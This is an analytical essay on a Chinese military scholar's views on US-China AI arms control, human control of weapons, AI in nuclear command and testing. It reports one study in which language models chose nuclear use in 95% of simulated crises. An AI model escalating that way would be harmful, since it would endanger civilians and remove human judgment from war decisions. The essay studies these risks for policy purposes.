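Zhu's proposals give a general direction, but critics can fairly call them too vague to test, and most of the useful content comes from other people. It is reasonable to reply that a newspaper article is no place for a draft agreement. It is less convincing to argue that an employee of a military university may have to leave the details to the government, because Zhou Bo named a model agreement and Xiao Qian listed specific exchanges, and both write under the same political system.

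Software is as hard to verify under trust measures as under a treaty, and a state could reprogram its boats on the eve of a war. Rules of behaviour are therefore most useful before then, while both sides still want to avoid an accident. CNAS gives the example of submarines in the First World War. The old rules for capturing merchant ships required a submarine to surface, where it was easy to sink, so navies abandoned the rules. Agreements on autonomous boats will probably fail in the same way if obeying them means losing the boats. A hotline doesn't depend on promises about software, so the verification problem hardly affects it.

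Zhu complains that American chip controls destroy trust. The 2025 article blames the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, and the "Chip 4" alliance, an American-led grouping with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, for making the rivalry fiercer. The complaint is a stronger objection to trust measures than to a treaty, since trust measures need some goodwill. Even so, the events of November 2026 count against it. The US Commerce Department tightened the controls on a Monday, extending them to computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad, and that Thursday Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes new friction over chips that week, but it did not stop the Shenzhen meeting.

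The larger risk may be how the governments have organised the talks. If trade negotiators run the AI dialogue, either side could withhold the incident channel to get a better deal on chips.

An American reader could also object that the 2025 article urges China to use AI for "overtaking on a curve", a Chinese expression for passing a rival while technology is changing. On this view, talk of trust is meant to keep the Americans calm until China is ahead. But a hotline doesn't slow either country down, and both governments want to win. In the interview where he praised the agreement on human involvement, Bessent also said that American laboratories must keep their lead.

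The objection is stronger against the tiered system of technical cooperation. Methods that make a civilian model more reliable can also make a weapon more reliable, and a country that expects China to use AI to overtake it has good reason not to share them. Zhu does not discuss this problem, which gives Washington a reason to accept the buffer zones and decline most of the cooperation.

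## Human control, nuclear weapons and testing

Zhu's firmest position on military AI is that life-and-death decisions must stay with people. This position rests on Scharre's argument that the laws of war bind only people, which Zhu and Long endorse in the 2019 review.

### Why the law needs a person

The laws of war require armies to attack only military targets and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. The review casts doubt on whether machines can do either reliably. Recognition software works well on targets that don't try to deceive it, but in many wars soldiers, police, insurgents and civilians are mixed together, and even trained soldiers struggle to tell them apart. Weighing harm to civilians is easy in space or the deep sea, where there are none, but very hard in a city. A machine may also fail to recognize that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight,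 or be fooled by one who is pretending to be.

These are claims about what AI could do in 2019, and they weaken as AI improves. The reviewers leave open whether machines will one day meet the legal tests. A better argument is that someone must answer for a wrongful killing. If a program kills civilians and nobody can be punished, the law can no longer deter the next such killing, however good the program is on average.

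There is also a humanitarian case for the machines, since they don't torture prisoners, rape or take revenge, and may aim more accurately than people. On the other side, Scharre gives the example of a little girl scouting for the Taliban, on whom a soldier might take pity but a machine would not. Zhu and Long themselves call this an essential difference between people and machines.

### The Tornado and the airliner

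The review uses two accidents to show the dangers of trusting machines too much or too little. In Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a friendly Tornado jet for a radar-homing missile and shot it down, which the review attributes to too much trust in the system. In the Persian Gulf in 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The review blames the crew for not relying enough on their automated equipment.

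Zhu and Long conclude that soldiers must trust a system to the right degree for the situation. They report Scharre's remedy of verifying what a system can do and keeping a person able to intervene as a "circuit breaker".

A human circuit breaker suits the Patriot accident better than the Vincennes one, where the crew made the fatal mistake. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while the crew believed it was descending towards them. Another person with the power to intervene would have helped only if that person had read the screen correctly. The Patriot battery also had people at its consoles, and their presence did not prevent the accident. Anyone acting as a circuit breaker therefore needs training and enough time to think, as well as a place in the procedure.

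The review describes Scharre's fear of a "flash war", in which autonomous systems react to each other faster than people can stop them, as trading programs have done in stock-market crashes. This could happen most easily in cyberspace, where systems interact within microseconds. Scharre also accepts that a person cannot approve every shot when many missiles arrive at once, and that only a fully autonomous weapon can keep fighting after it loses contact with its operators. Zhu and Long report these exceptions to human control without objecting. The exceptions are large, since a war between China and the United States would probably involve missile salvoes and jammed radios.

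### What human control does to stability

Human control also has a drawback that the reviewers do not mention. They say fully autonomous weapons make a first strike less tempting because they need no satellite link. A weapon that people can call back needs that link, which makes the satellites worth attacking. A state that insists on human control therefore gives up some first-strike stability to gain crisis stability.

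The trade-off is probably worthwhile. The review cites Khrushchev's warning to Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis that they were pulling on a knot that might become too tight for anyone to untie. Scharre worries that machines would keep escalating in such a crisis. Engineers can also reduce the disadvantage by making weapons stop or return when they lose their communications link. This keeps people in control, but the enemy can see that jamming works.

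### Zhu's silence on nuclear command

There appears to be no public statement by Zhu on AI in nuclear command and control. The 2019 review discusses nuclear deterrence only to explain stability, and neither the 2023 nor the 2025 article takes up the subject. Su and Yuan cite nothing by Zhu in their survey of Chinese writing on this very question. (The Zhu who appears in their notes is Zhu Rongsheng, a different person.)

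Long, a former student of Zhu's who co-wrote a book review with Zhu in 2019, has been much more direct. In a 2022 article that Su and Yuan quote, Long and Xu Nengwu urged the nuclear powers to sign agreements that would keep AI out of nuclear command and control and leave people in charge of every launch platform. They also opposed using uncrewed, AI-enabled craft to carry nuclear weapons. Zhu may well agree, but the book review is not evidence of that.

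In an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, Alex Richter cites a 2021 paper by analysts at the National University of Defense Technology, where Zhu works. They warned that AI-enabled cyberattacks could paralyse nuclear systems so quickly that a government would feel pressed to use its weapons, because it would have little time to find out who was responsible. Richter does not name the analysts, and many other people at the university write about AI, so Zhu's affiliation is not enough to credit the paper to him.

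Su and Yuan find broad agreement among Chinese experts that AI should only assist in strategic command and that people should make the final decision. The experts disagree about how much AI threatens nuclear deterrence. Some fear that it will help an enemy find and destroy mobile missiles. Others think that the major powers' weapons will remain hard enough to find that retaliation is certain, and that AI matters more in conventional war.

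### The 2024 statement and what it leaves open

The US and Chinese governments have gone further than Zhu has. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima, Peru, that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Within weeks, Saltini and Pan (2024) argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that the two countries needed to go beyond this statement, which is not binding and covers only the last step of a long process.

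A leader might have eight minutes to respond to a warning, after one program has classified a set of satellite signals as a missile attack and another has drafted three responses, none of which is to wait. If the leader picks the mildest, a human has made the decision, as the statement requires, but the programs have already determined most of it.

According to the Jamestown Foundation article, Chinese experts expect AI to screen warning data, separate real alarms from false ones and suggest responses to commanders. The Pentagon believes that China is building the sensors it would need to launch its missiles on warning, before an enemy warhead has exploded. If China launched on a false warning, it would unknowingly break the promise it has held to since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first.

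A warning program would be hard to train. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that it would have to learn from simulated data, because there have been hardly any real nuclear attacks. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Scharre's book, which Zhu helped translate, opens with this episode. Horowitz worries that a government with better software might have fewer officers on watch, or that a future officer in Petrov's position might believe the machine.

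Horowitz argues more broadly that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first and may trust it too little after it has improved, which resembles the review's lesson from the two accidents. AI could therefore make nuclear weapons safer at one time and more dangerous at another. Horowitz expects states that are sure they could retaliate after an attack to take fewer risks with AI. On this reasoning, China has more reason to take those risks than the United States, because its arsenal is growing but still much smaller.

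AI can also influence a nuclear decision from outside the nuclear system. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, considers the use of AI in neighbouring systems all but certain, for example in intelligence software and conventional sensors. Leaders may then not know that AI has shaped the information they receive. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

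Shanahan also notes that Britain, France and the United States made a broader promise in 2022, to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" would cover early warning and the drafting of options. An early version of the American declaration on military AI had the same wording, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Adding "informing" to the Biden-Xi formula would close much of the gap on paper, though neither the United States nor China could easily check whether the other was complying.

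AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. It argues that headlines about such results distract from more realistic threats. No government is known to be planning to give a language model the launch codes, and it is much easier to imagine a tired officer accepting a program's summary.

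### Testing and audits

In the 2025 article, Zhu writes more about checking AI than about who should control it. The recommendations are for China's national security system, which includes the police and infrastructure protection as well as the armed forces. Zhu does not propose showing any of the results to foreigners, so the last column of the table is an inference about what another state would need.

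| Measure | What it would do | What could reassure another state |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision graded by use | Apply different rules to different uses of AI | The grades, and where weapons fall |
| "Negative list" | Mark off core areas of national security for special restrictions | The entries on nuclear weapons |
| "Secure and controllable" testing | Leave room to try out new technology | The conditions a system must meet before service |
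| Algorithm audits | Examine how programs work | Who the auditors are, and whether they can stop a system |
| Explainable AI | Show why a program reached its result | Evidence that operators can use the explanations under pressure |
| Formal verification | Prove mathematically that software meets its specification | The specification and the proof |

Zhu presents the six in different ways. The testing mechanism comes under incentives for innovation, and Zhu says it is meant to leave "institutional space" for exploring new technology. That sounds more like a protected trial area for developers than a test that weapons must pass. Formal verification appears only in a passage on trends, as one way to balance performance against reliability. Explainability appears in that passage too, and again in the recommendations, where Zhu calls for explainable algorithms that can resist interference.

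The Patriot accident shows the limits of such methods. Engineers might prove that a battery will never fire without an order from its crew, because that rule is easy to state exactly, but they could not prove that every object the battery identifies as a missile is one, because nobody can fully specify how a friendly jet looks on radar. An on-screen explanation might have made the crew hesitate, if they had time to read it. Realistic trials with friendly aircraft would probably have helped more.

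No army will share its full test results, because a list of the conditions in which a target-recognition program fails would show an enemy how to defeat it. China and the United States could more easily exchange their testing methods and say which kinds of system must pass the tests. Each would still have to trust the other's assurance that the version in service was the one that passed. Even so, knowing that the other side tests for accidents could make an officer slower to interpret a malfunction as an attack.

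The United States has shown little interest in this. Its diplomats reportedly helped remove the reliability requirement from the Geneva text on autonomous weapons. Zhu's measures would at least give China something to offer if it wanted to.

### Machines as decision-makers

In the 2025 article, Zhu also writes that intelligent systems have grown from tools into "decision-making subjects" in some settings, which is hard to reconcile with the 2019 review. The examples are software that blocks cyberattacks automatically and the changing deployment of troops in military command. Zhu describes a move away from human-centred decisions towards a structure that relies mainly on data and algorithms, with people supervising.

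The two texts need not contradict each other, but they are consistent only if "life-and-death decision" in the review means little more than the order to fire. Deploying troops decides who will be in danger, and if a program makes that decision while an officer only supervises, the officer has moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Blocking a cyberattack, by contrast, usually kills nobody. Zhu is also describing a trend, not recommending every part of it, and the article warns that opaque algorithms may make it impossible to hold anyone accountable, which was Zhu's worry in 2017.

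Even that order may leave a person little to decide. Zhu describes American exercises in which four AI systems cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from several hours to less than a minute. He presents this as an example of what AI can do for command and does not discuss what a person could usefully check in that time.

According to Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces. Meanwhile, the army's newspaper, the PLA Daily, maintains that commanders will stay in charge. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles. The number explicitly stating that a human commander makes the final decision when AI is used rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.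 Coverage of AI as a whole grew more slowly, from 967 articles to 2,513.

Lim cautions that these keyword counts from an official newspaper show what the Chinese military has committed itself to, which may differ from what its officers believe. The counts do show that Zhu's principle is the military's standard position, so he needed no particular courage to hold it.

Human control depends on experienced commanders, and China has been losing them. In January 2026 it announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim calls them the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. Five of the six commission members appointed under Xi in 2022 have now gone. Lim's interpretation is that Xi distrusts the generals and hopes machines will make up for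 them, though China's interest in military AI is much older than the purge. It would still be a bad time to rely on human judgement as the safeguard, because an officer newly promoted into a purged command has less experience to draw on in overruling a program, and good reason to fear being blamed if the program turns out to be right.
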